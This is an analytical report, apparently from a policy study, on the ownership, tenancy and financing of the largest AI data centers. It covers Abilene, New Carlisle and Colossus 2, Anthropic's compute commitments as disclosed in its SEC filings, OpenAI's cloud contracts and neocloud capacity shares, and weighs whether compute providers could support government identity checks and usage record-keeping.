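Epoch AI lists the chip owner and users of each site where it can, and marks each name as "confident", "likely" or "speculative". Its documentation covers 96 sites and lists an owner for 86 and a user for 71, so about one site in four has no listed user, not even a speculative one. Epoch AI says the arrangement between a cloud company and an AI developer at a given site is often secret.

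The user labels are also less certain than the owner labels. Globaia's *Datacenter buildout* (2026), a copy of the data from September, marks CoreWeave's ownership of sites in Dalton, Georgia, and in Norway as confident, but OpenAI's use of both as speculative. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* likewise lists Amazon as the owner and Anthropic as a speculative user.

The downloadable data needs checking before it is used for counts. Epoch AI's June 2026 table, which tracks the largest site over time, contains a row called "TEST for cooling quantities" that repeats the figures for Google's Omaha site, so adding up the table would count that site twice. For Google's sites, the table lists Google DeepMind as the owner and leaves the user blank, apparently because a column shifted. It also lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024, although Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates Anthropic's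 agreement to May 2026. The site records are safer to use because they keep the owner, the user and the confidence label in separate fields.

### The five largest

The sizes here are Epoch AI's at the end of November 2026.

| Site | Million H100e | IT power (megawatts) | Chip owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1.475 | 1,246 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI and outside developers |
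| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1.019 | 824 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 0.818 | 1,037 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 0.770 | 676 | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 0.769 | 636 | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft |

Together they have 4.85 million H100e and 28 percent of the IT power in the database. If the database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, the five sites have very roughly 13 percent of it. The division by type of user is:

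owned by one company, used by another: (1.019 + 0.818) ÷ 4.851 = 38 percent

used only by the owner: 0.770 ÷ 4.851 = 16 percent

both kinds of user: (1.475 + 0.769) ÷ 4.851 = 46 percent

The ranking of the last three sites is unreliable because the differences between them are much smaller than the likely error. Epoch AI's figure for Prometheus alone has ranged from 0.54 to 0.77 million H100e in its recent publications. The 38 percent also includes the two newest buildings at each of Abilene and New Carlisle, which the researchers count as running because similar buildings were finished in about the same amount of time. Without them, the share is 32 percent.

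The two mixed sites, Colossus 2 and Fairwater Atlanta, matter more because the rented share of the five sites passes half if outside developers use more than about a quarter of the two sites' combined capacity.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, last updated in August, lists Anthropic and Cursor as users alongside SpaceXAI. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, by measuredai, reports that Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, paid with data and intellectual property instead of cash. Cursor ran part of the training of its own model, Composer, at the site. In June SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor, which would make Cursor's work there in-house rather than an outside customer's.

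The start-up Reflection AI then agreed to pay $150 million a month from July for chips at Colossus 2, according to Saleem's *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its Mish-Mash Of GPUs*. At the $1.34 per H100e-hour used earlier for Meta's contracts, that would pay for about 150,000 H100e, or a tenth of the site. Anthropic's share is harder to estimate because the database does not show how much of a site each user has.

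Fairwater Atlanta probably provides OpenAI with computing power for training, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI would be one of the site's biggest customers. If OpenAI uses most of the site, more than half of the computing power at the five sites is rented, even without counting all of the outside users at Colossus 2.

Meta is the only user of Prometheus, but it does not own every building there. The site combines tents, ordinary data centers and colocation facilities (buildings where a landlord provides space and power and the tenant brings its own machines), according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*. Meta therefore rents some of its space there, but it does not rent computing.

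Outsiders can still learn something about such a site. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* describes an infrared drone video from August 2026 in which the roof vents of four of six tents glowed. A nearby power plant was running at about 69 percent of capacity, close to the two-thirds of tents with glowing vents. A government could use the same methods to check whether Meta's machines were running, but not what they were computing.

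### Why Google is missing from the list

Google owns more AI chips than anyone else but has none of the five largest sites. In the June table, excluding the test row, 14 Google sites were running with about 1.8 million H100e, and the largest had 0.31 million. Adding all 14 to the five would lower the share of capacity at sites with a separate owner and user from 38 to about 28 percent, and Google has added chips since June. Ranking by site therefore makes rented computing look more common than it is, because Google, the largest developer that trains in-house, spreads its chips across many sites.

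Google can do this because it trains Gemini across several data centers. Microsoft is moving toward the same approach and has linked Fairwater Atlanta to a sister site in Wisconsin, about 700 miles away. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* quotes an employee as saying that training now needs "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that".

Epoch AI, by contrast, treats buildings as one site if they are less than about 10 kilometers apart and have the same chip owner or facility operator, whether or not a network connects them. A site in its database is therefore not quite the same as a cluster. A per-site threshold could miss a training run that used three sites, while a rule that added up everything a provider supplied to one customer would not.

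### Abilene and New Carlisle, layer by layer

These two sites are the clearest cases of a large campus with one outside user. They are arranged quite differently underneath.

| Layer | Stargate Abilene | New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Owner not recorded in the database | 1,200 acres of former farmland that Amazon developed |
| Builder | Crusoe, with contractors | Amazon |
| Buildings | Eight, each with 103 megawatts of IT power | 18 in use, more planned |
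| Chips | Oracle's, about 400,000 Nvidia B200s and B300s | Amazon's, its own Trainium2 |
| Operation | Oracle runs the cloud service; another company, apparently Crusoe, runs the buildings | Amazon |
| User | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Financing | SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle listed as backers | Amazon's, at a reported $11 billion |

At Abilene, nearly every layer belongs to a different company. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* treats Oracle as the owner of the chips but not as the operator of the facility. Crusoe, the neocloud that announced the opening of the first phase, appears to operate it. The site cost about $31 billion in total, and by Epoch AI's general formula about two-thirds of that went to chips and other computing equipment.

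The financing is the least clear part. Epoch AI lists SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle as backers, but heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reported during construction that Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank. Owners can also pledge chips or whole sites as collateral for loans, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, so a lender may have a claim on machines it never sees.

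OpenAI is better described as a tenant at Abilene than as a customer, because ordinary cloud customers don't have a campus to themselves or help to finance it. Oracle does call it a customer, and an Oracle executive said on an earnings call in September 2026 that six of the eight buildings had been "delivered to the customer".

"Owner in all but name" overstates OpenAI's position, because OpenAI could give up planned capacity and someone else could choose the next tenant. According to Lockwood, who keeps a public list of large AI data centers and leaves out rumors, OpenAI and Oracle gave up a planned expansion of six more buildings, and Crusoe leased that capacity, about 700 megawatts, to Microsoft.

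New Carlisle is simpler, because Amazon built the campus and designed, owns and runs the chips, while Anthropic uses them. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports a cost of $11 billion, which probably leaves out the chips, since Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the full cost so far at $39 billion. Anthropic is an Amazon customer in the ordinary sense, though a very large one. When the first seven buildings opened, all of their nearly 500,000 chips went to training and running Claude, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025).

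### What the chip owners can see

Oracle and Amazon can each count the chip-hours that their tenant uses, but as with OpenAI's whole fleet, they could not tell from the count alone when a frontier run was under way. At a third of peak speed, Abilene performs 10^25 operations in about eight hours and New Carlisle in about ten.

They could learn more from how the work is spread across the buildings. Each building at Abilene has about 50,000 GPUs. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra there on just over 100,000 GPUs, the run took up the equivalent of two buildings, a quarter of the finished campus. Oracle runs the network between the machines, so it could probably tell that this many chips were working on one job and for how many weeks, but it would not learn which model the run produced.

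Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that New Carlisle is part of Project Rainier, Amazon's programme of data centers for Anthropic, which extends over three states. Amazon can add up Anthropic's use across all of its own sites, but it cannot see what Anthropic does on Google's chips or at Colossus.

### Whether they could shut the tenant off

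As operators, both companies have the technical means to end the tenant's access. Whether they would do so depends on the contract terms and on what they and the tenant would lose.

The chip owner's loss is easiest to estimate at Abilene. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, the site would earn about $1 billion a month, so Oracle would lose that much for every month that OpenAI neither used the chips nor paid for them. Oracle might find another tenant, because almost any AI developer can use Nvidia chips and Microsoft took the expansion that OpenAI did not want. Amazon might find it harder to replace Anthropic, since fewer developers have written their software for Trainium.

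A cut-off would hurt the tenant more at New Carlisle than at Abilene. At the end of 2025, New Carlisle had about 40 percent of Anthropic's estimated computing power, while Abilene, then a quarter built, had about 15 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic could continue with its other suppliers, but not at the same scale. The threat to Anthropic is therefore real, but a cut-off would be expensive for Amazon, which is also an investor in the company. Amazon seems very unlikely to cut Anthropic off on its own initiative. It might well do so under a government order, which may be enough for a regulator.

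### Is an identity check pointless with one tenant?

Providers know their customers at these sites. Amazon started clearing land at New Carlisle in February 2024, and the first buildings were running by June 2025. By then it had been building for its customer for sixteen months, and an identity check would have given neither Amazon nor the government any new information.

Tenants at the largest sites can change. Colossus 1 went from in-house use to Anthropic in 2026, Colossus 2 took on at least three outside users within months, and the Abilene expansion passed to Microsoft. At Fairwater Atlanta, two more buildings are going up, and Epoch AI does not know whether Microsoft is the tenant. Requiring providers to report every change of user would keep a government up to date, but the gain at the largest sites would be small because the public learned about the changes at Colossus 1, Colossus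 2 and Abilene without such a requirement.

The better reply is that providers have records of use that outsiders lack. Outsiders estimate when a building at Abilene starts running by looking at its chillers and the cars parked beside it. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March 2026, but in April Oracle said that only 200 megawatts were in operation, which meant the first two buildings. Epoch AI then moved its estimate for Buildings 3 and 4 to late May. In September, a remark on Oracle's earnings call showed that six buildings were ready, and in October Epoch AI raised its estimate of the site's size from 509,000 to 764,000 H100e, as its *AI data centers updates* records. Oracle knows the exact day each building started running. If providers had to log how many chips each customer had and how many worked together on one job, a government could compare those logs with what OpenAI reports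 about its own training.

The government could ask OpenAI for the same logs, but it would then have only OpenAI's account, as with Google and Meta. Oracle's records provide a second account only if Oracle is willing to contradict its tenant, and it has a strong reason not to contradict one worth $1 billion a month. Penalties for false records would have to outweigh that incentive. On balance, a single-tenant site makes the identity check nearly useless but leaves the case for record-keeping intact, though the records come from a less independent provider than the proponents had in mind.

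Outsiders still don't know who uses some sites. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed no chip owner or user for DayOne Nusajaya, a site in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, with about 280,000 H100e. If those chips formed one cluster and ran at a third of their peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under two weeks. Someone at the site knows who the customer is, and the US export rule of November 2026 is aimed at sites like this.

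Even in the United States, the public may not know who uses a very large site. QTS, the company that built Fairwater Atlanta, has another campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which may eventually exceed 2 million H100e. The database listed no owner or user for it until the end of October, and now lists Meta only as speculation. If that is right, Meta will bring its own chips and QTS will be its landlord, so a check on companies that sell computing would not apply.

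## What contracts and securities filings show

Satellite images can show that a data center is running, but not who pays for it or on what terms. Contracts contain that information, but AI developers rarely publish them. The nearest public substitute is the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic's became public on 26 October 2026.

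The filing confirms that Anthropic rents almost all the computing power it uses. However, less than a third of the spending it has committed to will go to the three big cloud companies. About a fifth is rent on chips that finance vehicles buy and lease to it, and it isn't clear that Anthropic uses those chips through a compute provider.

### How far to trust a prospectus

The prospectus is the part of the registration statement written for investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement contains a materially false claim when it takes effect, and the company cannot defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. An outside auditor checks the annual accounts, though usually not figures for part of a year. Dollar amounts and contract terms in a prospectus are therefore better evidence than a press release. Its risk warnings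 are weaker evidence, because the same liability encourages a company to list everything that could go wrong.

The SEC does not vouch for the contents of these filings. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, carries the standard notices that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus and that its contents may change. They had already changed since October, when Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) left the share price blank. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes that Anthropic had also redacted its total spending commitments. Anthropic filled in that total on 2 November.

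According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic names the kinds of chip it uses but gives no share for each and no figure in gigawatts. It describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides that resource among training, research and customers, or among sites. The filing can therefore show whom Anthropic pays, but not where it trained a particular model.

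### What Anthropic spent

Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free use of Claude accounted for at most $0.64 billion, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, for training, research and the company's own use of its models.

The bill for the third quarter was $9.86 billion, more than for the first half of the year. Part of the reason may be that customers wanted more capacity than Anthropic had reserved. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), it had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices.

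By contrast, Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). xAI spent about $6 billion in 2024 on a site that reached between 100,000 and 200,000 H100s. At that price, $482 million would buy 8,000 to 16,000 H100s, even if all of it went on chips and the buildings to hold them. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs 39,000. Anthropic could not have done such a run on what it bought in those six months, so its accounts support the claim that it trains on other companies' machines about as strongly as accounts can.

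### The minimums owed to three cloud companies

Anthropic's largest cloud contracts are take-or-pay, meaning it owes an agreed sum whether or not it uses the capacity. The amounts below are from the 2 November amendment, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
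| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | $6.7 billion | Serious breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it has not delivered |

The Google and Amazon contracts contain a "true-up" clause. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on an earlier confidential draft, quotes it as "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference". If Anthropic spent $80 billion with Amazon by April 2036, it would owe another $30 billion. Google's minimum rose from $111.1 billion in that draft to $114.5 billion in the October version because the two companies kept amending the contract.

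The three minimums average about $34 billion a year, while third-quarter spending ran at an annual rate of about $39 billion. Actual payments could be higher than the minimums and will follow the delivery of capacity.

At least one of these contracts explicitly covers training. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion on up to 5 gigawatts of capacity to train and run Claude. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes Amazon's Rainier campus as dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models.

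Only a serious breach by Amazon frees Anthropic from the $110 billion minimum. If Amazon cut Anthropic off on its own judgment, it might commit such a breach and lose the guaranteed revenue. Cloud contracts usually let a provider suspend service when the law requires it, so Amazon would be much safer acting on a government order. This is another reason to expect large providers to act on orders rather than on suspicion.

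Anthropic also warns investors in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which develop rival models, may "gain insight" into its business and its computing needs (quoted in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, which covers the filing's section on suppliers in detail). This is a risk warning, so it doesn't prove that the cloud companies watch Anthropic's use closely, but it fits the proponents' assumption that a provider learns a good deal about a large customer without reading its data.

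It is less clear how independent these providers are. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and can invest $20 billion more, according to Mint. Its stake cannot exceed 12 percent, and it has no votes or board seat. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon therefore can't control Anthropic as a parent company would, but it would lose money as an investor, compute provider and reseller if Anthropic had to stop work.

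### Who owns, houses and runs the leased chips

Anthropic's largest single commitment is about $161.2 billion in rent, excluding interest, for TPUs that it leases for five years through Broadcom, which develops them with Google. None of the three companies will own most of these chips.

In June 2026, Compute SPV, a company created for the purpose, bought about 1 gigawatt of TPUs, roughly a million chips, for $35 billion and leased them to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*, which relays Financial Times reporting. Anthropic had no credit rating, so banks would not lend it enough to buy the chips. According to the article, Google and Broadcom did not want to keep them on their own books.

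Apollo, an investment firm, is in effect the owner. Its unit Atlas SP Partners put up $0.8 billion of equity, about 2 percent of the total, according to the Chinese financial reporter 董, who relays a Bloomberg report in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*. The rest was debt, and Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of it. If Anthropic stops paying, the vehicle sells the chips, and Broadcom makes up any shortfall on the guaranteed part.

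A second deal, worth $63 billion, followed on 26 October, with deliveries from 2027. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that another new company will buy the equipment with money from three banks and the investment firm Blackstone. If the equipment sells for less than 72.5 percent of the amount outstanding, Broadcom will pay the difference. With $40 billion outstanding, for example, 72.5 percent is $29 billion, so Broadcom would pay $14 billion if the equipment sold for $15 billion. The financiers need to know whether Anthropic can pay and what used TPUs are worth, but not what Anthropic computes.

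These purchases account for much of the $161.2 billion. CNA's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* puts the commitment for capacity starting in 2027 at $125.2 billion. The remaining $36 billion is probably the June deal, which is about that size.

The buildings again belong to other companies. The Russian trade publication ServerNews reports in *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* that TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, which began as cryptocurrency miners and already had access to large amounts of electricity, house leased TPUs at their sites, while the neocloud Fluidstack manages the infrastructure. Google has also guaranteed ten such projects totaling 2.4 gigawatts, and The Decoder reports that it could owe up to $44 billion if every lease failed.

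| Layer | Leased TPUs | Amazon's New Carlisle, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Former cryptocurrency miners, with guarantees from Google | Amazon |
| Title to the chips | Finance vehicles | Amazon |
| Operation | Fluidstack manages the infrastructure; Anthropic's own part is unclear | Amazon |
| User | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who loses if Anthropic stops paying | Broadcom, Google, lenders | Amazon |

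Whether Anthropic is using a compute provider here depends on what Fluidstack does. A cloud company keeps the machines powered, cooled and repaired, and it also grants access to them and records who used how many for how long. If Fluidstack does both jobs, it is a compute provider in the proponents' sense, although a much smaller one than Amazon. If it does only the first, nobody but Anthropic has the usage records, and the closest outside evidence is electricity meter readings.

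Anthropic's description supports the second possibility but does not settle it. Under the approach, which Anthropic calls "Anthropic Direct", partners find the land, power and buildings and manage the data centers, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment, Forlini reports. This closely matches the arrangement described at the beginning as leased chips in a rented building. A rule for anyone who operates a large cluster would apply either to Fluidstack or to Anthropic. If it applied to Anthropic, the government would again depend on the developer's own records.

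Epoch AI had expected Anthropic to own some TPUs from 2026 because of a $21 billion order. That may prove right by Epoch AI's informal standard, which credits chips to whoever controls them. But legal title to the leased chips belongs to a company with no computing business.

The June purchase was for 1 gigawatt, and an April agreement covers another 3.5 gigawatts. Once the chips arrive, the leased TPUs alone would be about three times Anthropic's whole capacity at the end of 2025, which was about 1.4 gigawatts by OpenAI's account. They would nearly match the 5 gigawatts that Anthropic may eventually take from Amazon.

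### Why the published totals differ

News reports have put Anthropic's computing commitments at between $518 billion and more than $900 billion, mostly because their totals include different things.

| Total | First reported | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | 29 September | Six partners in a confidential draft |
| $542 to $567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of signed deals plus $125 to $150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 |
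| $782 to $807 billion | 26 October or soon after | Nine named deals, mixing minimums, maximums and estimates |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same, updated |

The lowest figure is easy to rebuild from the amounts that CNA gives for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, xAI and AMD:

111.1 + 110 + 31.4 + 161.2 + 84.5 + 20 = $518.2 billion

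The first four add up to $413.7 billion, or 80 percent of the total, which matches Anthropic's statement that about 80 percent was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The xAI deals, which Anthropic can mostly leave on 90 days' notice, make up about four-fifths of the rest, and AMD makes up the remainder.

The $567 billion figure relies on a date that is probably wrong. Forlini writes that Anthropic signed the $417 billion of deals on 31 December 2025, but the large Google and Amazon contracts date from March and April 2026, and Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments were only about $55 billion at the end of 2025. The $417 billion more likely covers deals signed after 31 December, which would leave out earlier contracts such as the November 2025 one with Microsoft.

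Tom's Hardware reached its figure of about $800 billion by adding up the deals that Anthropic names. The sum includes up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI that Anthropic may never spend, and the later TPU capacity, for which Anthropic has given only an estimate. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts only the six suppliers of cloud capacity and gets at least $475 billion.

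Anthropic's own total is higher than any of these. It excludes the $125 to $150 billion of later TPU capacity and more than $20 billion of AMD equipment because neither deal has a fixed price, but it extends further into the future, to 2045, and includes long leases that the news organizations didn't list. Only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

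The makeup of the total matters more than its size for determining who provides the computing. The breakdown below uses the 2 November total, the amendment's amounts for the three cloud companies, and the other amounts Anthropic disclosed in October.

| Counterparty | Billion dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Amazon and Microsoft, cloud minimums | 276.2 | 31% |
| Chip leases through Broadcom | 161.2 | 18% |
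| SpaceXAI, maximum | 120.5 | 13% |
| Neoclouds Nscale and Lambda | 85.9 | 10% |
| Everything else | 251.6 | 28% |

The last row is what remains after subtraction, and it would be larger if Anthropic did not count the SpaceXAI maximum in full. It probably consists largely of building leases, some of them for 20 years, such as the $19 billion lease of a TeraWulf campus in Kentucky. Because the figures mix spending on buildings with spending on computing, the shares are only a rough guide to who will supply the chips. Anthropic may also spend more than the minimum with a cloud company. Even so, the large cloud companies are clearly not the only route to computing at this scale. Anthropic's suppliers now include a rival AI developer, several neoclouds and a group of investors, and each can see only its own part of Anthropic's work.

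### OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI has filed for a share sale only confidentially, so no public document lists its commitments and exit rights the way Anthropic's does. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the sale won't happen in 2026. OpenAI's suppliers are the better source. In an annual report, Nvidia mentioned an "AI research and deployment company" that buys cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia is liable for that statement, but it gave neither a name nor an amount.

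The companies announced most of the main contracts in 2025, and the values here are as they stood then.

| Host | Announced value | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | More than $300 billion over five years | July and September 2025 |
| Microsoft | A further $250 billion of Azure services | October 2025 |
| Amazon | $38 billion over seven years | November 2025 |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | March to September 2025 |

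These are headline values, and some may have changed, since Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their partnership in April 2026. The Oracle contract averages $60 billion a year, nearly four times what OpenAI reportedly spent on all cloud computing in 2025, so much of it depends on sites that did not exist when the companies signed. The $500 billion often quoted for Stargate is the planned cost of a building program, not a sum that OpenAI owes to a host. CNA notes that OpenAI expects to share that cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX.

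All four hosts are separate companies from OpenAI, and three of them are hyperscalers. On this evidence, OpenAI fits the popular version of the premise better than any other leading developer. One customer can also matter a great deal to a provider, since Oracle would have to replace about $60 billion a year in revenue if OpenAI left.

### SpaceX as a landlord

SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in mid-2026, and its prospectus contains the first terms of its business with Anthropic. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the analyst newsletter capefearadvisors, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at two clusters, and either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice.

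That is expensive. Colossus 1 has about 276,000 H100e, so if the money paid for that site alone, the price would be:

$1.25 billion ÷ (276,000 × 730 hours) ≈ $6.20 per H100e-hour

The second cluster lowers the price by an unknown amount. But even if Anthropic had received every chip running at Colossus 2 in April, about 550,000 H100e, it would pay about $2.07, well above the $1.34 that Epoch AI assumes for long contracts. Anthropic tells investors that capacity bought at short notice typically costs more, and it needed machines that already existed.

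Between May and October 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX signed deals worth up to $120.5 billion. Payments rise to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Anthropic cannot cancel during initial periods that end in January and March 2027. After that, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so the last required payments could fall around June 2027. Seven months at the full rate, from December to June, would cost about $22 billion, so most of the $120.5 billion is optional.

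The monthly payment also helps estimate how much of Colossus 2 outside developers use, which the site records left open. More than half of the computing power at the five largest sites is rented if outside developers use more than about 0.59 million H100e at Colossus 2 and Fairwater Atlanta together, or 0.86 million including Colossus 1. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic alone would reach 0.86 million unless SpaceX charges it more than about $4.90 per H100e-hour, assuming all of the capacity is at the two Colossus sites. It seems likely that more than half of the computing power at the five largest sites will be rented by the end of 2026.

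SpaceX also rents capacity to Reflection AI and Google. Reflection AI's $150 million a month is about an eighth of what Anthropic first agreed to pay, and Google uses the capacity it rents to serve its own cloud customers.

It is only partly known whether these tenants train at SpaceX's sites. Cursor did, before SpaceX agreed to buy it. Anthropic has not said which work it does where, and the answer may change from week to week because it has built software that assigns tasks to chips across all its suppliers. The reported technical reason for leasing out Colossus 1 is its mix of three chip types. That suggests it is used to serve customers, since each user request needs only a few chips, which can all be of one type. But generating attempts for reinforcement learning, which is part of training, also needs only a few chips at a time. Colossus 1 is therefore an unlikely place to pre-train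 a large Claude model but quite a plausible one for later stages of training. Colossus 2 has newer and more uniform chips and could host both kinds of work.

SpaceX is an unusual provider for a customer check. It develops Grok, a direct competitor to Claude, so it has less reason than Amazon to protect its customer, and it can end the contract without alleging a breach. That gives it a more usable right to withdraw than the cloud companies appear to have. But withdrawal requires 90 days' notice, which is about as long as a large training run takes. The 90-day notice period also makes the arrangement less durable. If either company gave notice when the initial periods end, SpaceXAI could have its chips back for in-house use by the middle of 2027.

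## Neoclouds

A neocloud buys chips to rent them out, so it always has an outside customer, whereas SpaceX rents out chips that it bought mainly for its own models. In mid-June 2026, neoclouds owned about 4 percent of the computing power at the large AI sites in Epoch AI's database. The share is 11 percent if Oracle counts as a neocloud, and 21 percent if SpaceX does too. All three figures are probably too low, because neoclouds spread their chips over many sites too small for the database.

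### CoreWeave and Nebius

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, doubled its operating capacity in the first nine months of 2026. In its third-quarter results, CoreWeave (2026) reported more than 1.7 gigawatts of active power and more than 4.6 gigawatts under contract, which includes sites where no chips are running yet. Epoch AI put its fleet at about 0.85 million H100e at the end of 2025, when it had 850 megawatts. If everything added since consists of GB200s or similar chips, at about 1,210 H100e per megawatt, the fleet is now:

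0.85 million + (850 megawatts × 1,210) ≈ 1.9 million H100e

That is slightly more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The world's stock of AI chips has probably at least doubled too, so CoreWeave may still own only about 4 percent of it.

Few of these chips are at giant campuses. CoreWeave's *2Q26 Results* (2026) lists 51 active data centers totaling about 1.5 gigawatts, an average of roughly 30 megawatts each. A data center of that size holds at most about 36,000 H100e, slightly too few for a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations but nine times what a 10^25 run of the same length needs. Epoch AI's June data include only three CoreWeave sites.

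CoreWeave has few large customers. Its quarterly filing, CoreWeave (2026), reports that two customers provided 45 and 20 percent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. They are almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Customers who had committed to a contract provided 98 percent of revenue. The other 2 percent, about $40 million, came from customers who rent on demand. At $2 an hour, their combined spending would pay for about 9,000 H100s running all quarter, less than a quarter of what a 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs.

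CoreWeave's dependence on one customer is falling. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, no customer made up more than 35 percent of its backlog (signed business it has yet to bill) at the end of 2025, compared with 85 percent a year earlier. The backlog was then $66.8 billion. At full value, OpenAI's contracts, worth up to $22.4 billion, would be about a third of that, and Meta's $14.2 billion would be about a fifth.

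Nebius, based in Amsterdam, had revenue of $981 million in the third quarter, according to CNA's *Nebius beats quarterly revenue estimates on strong AI demand* (2026), a little over 25% of CoreWeave's. Nebius has 4 gigawatts under contract, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд и безубыточность* (2026), but much less in operation. In late 2025 it expected to connect only 0.8 to 1 gigawatt during 2026, according to Converge Digest, and some of the capacity it rents from other companies has since been delayed until 2027.

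Nebius also relies heavily on Microsoft, through a contract worth $17.4 billion to $19.4 billion. At the end of September it had $38.7 billion of signed work still to deliver, according to Zacks' *NBIS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates on AI Cloud Growth, Asset-Light Gains* (2026). The full Microsoft contract equals 45 to 50 percent of that backlog, but Microsoft's actual share is somewhat lower because Nebius had already delivered some of the work.

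### The share under three definitions

Epoch AI lists five sites where a neocloud owns the chips. The June sizes are the latest dated before 21 June 2026, and the November sizes are projections Epoch AI made in June. The last column uses the earlier rule of thumb that 39,000 H100s complete 10^26 operations in 90 days.

| Site | Chip owner | H100e, mid-June | H100e, end of November (projected) | Listed user | Largest 90-day run at the projected size |
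|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denton, Texas | CoreWeave | 130,000 | 250,000 | None | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| Marble, North Carolina | CoreWeave | 79,000 | 79,000 | None | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| Helios | CoreWeave | 0 | 160,000 | Microsoft | 4.1 × 10^26 |
| Lake Mariner | Fluidstack | 110,000 | 270,000 | Anthropic, G42 | 6.9 × 10^26 |
| Sines, Portugal | Nscale | 32,000 | 32,000 | Microsoft | 0.8 × 10^26 |

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi. At their projected sizes, Denton and Lake Mariner could each complete a training run as large as the one estimated earlier for GPT-6 Astra.

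The June data cover 41 running sites with 8.4 million H100e in total, leaving out the test row. The neocloud share under each definition is:

| Who counts as a neocloud | Large sites, mid-June 2026 | Large sites, end of November 2026 | All AI chips, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, Fluidstack, Nscale and similar firms | 0.35 million (4%) | 0.79 million (7%) | 4 to 21% |
| The same, plus Oracle | 0.95 million (11%) | 1.89 million (17%) | 9 to 26% |
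| The same, plus Oracle and SpaceX | 1.79 million (21%) | 3.65 million (32%) | 12 to 29% |

The November column is less reliable than the other site column. It uses the end-of-November sizes given earlier for the five largest sites and the June projections for the rest, and it leaves out every site that Epoch AI added after June. It also leaves out the QTS campus in Cedar Rapids. Epoch AI had expected that campus to open in November with 0.99 million H100e, which would have made it one of the five largest sites, but it was not among them.

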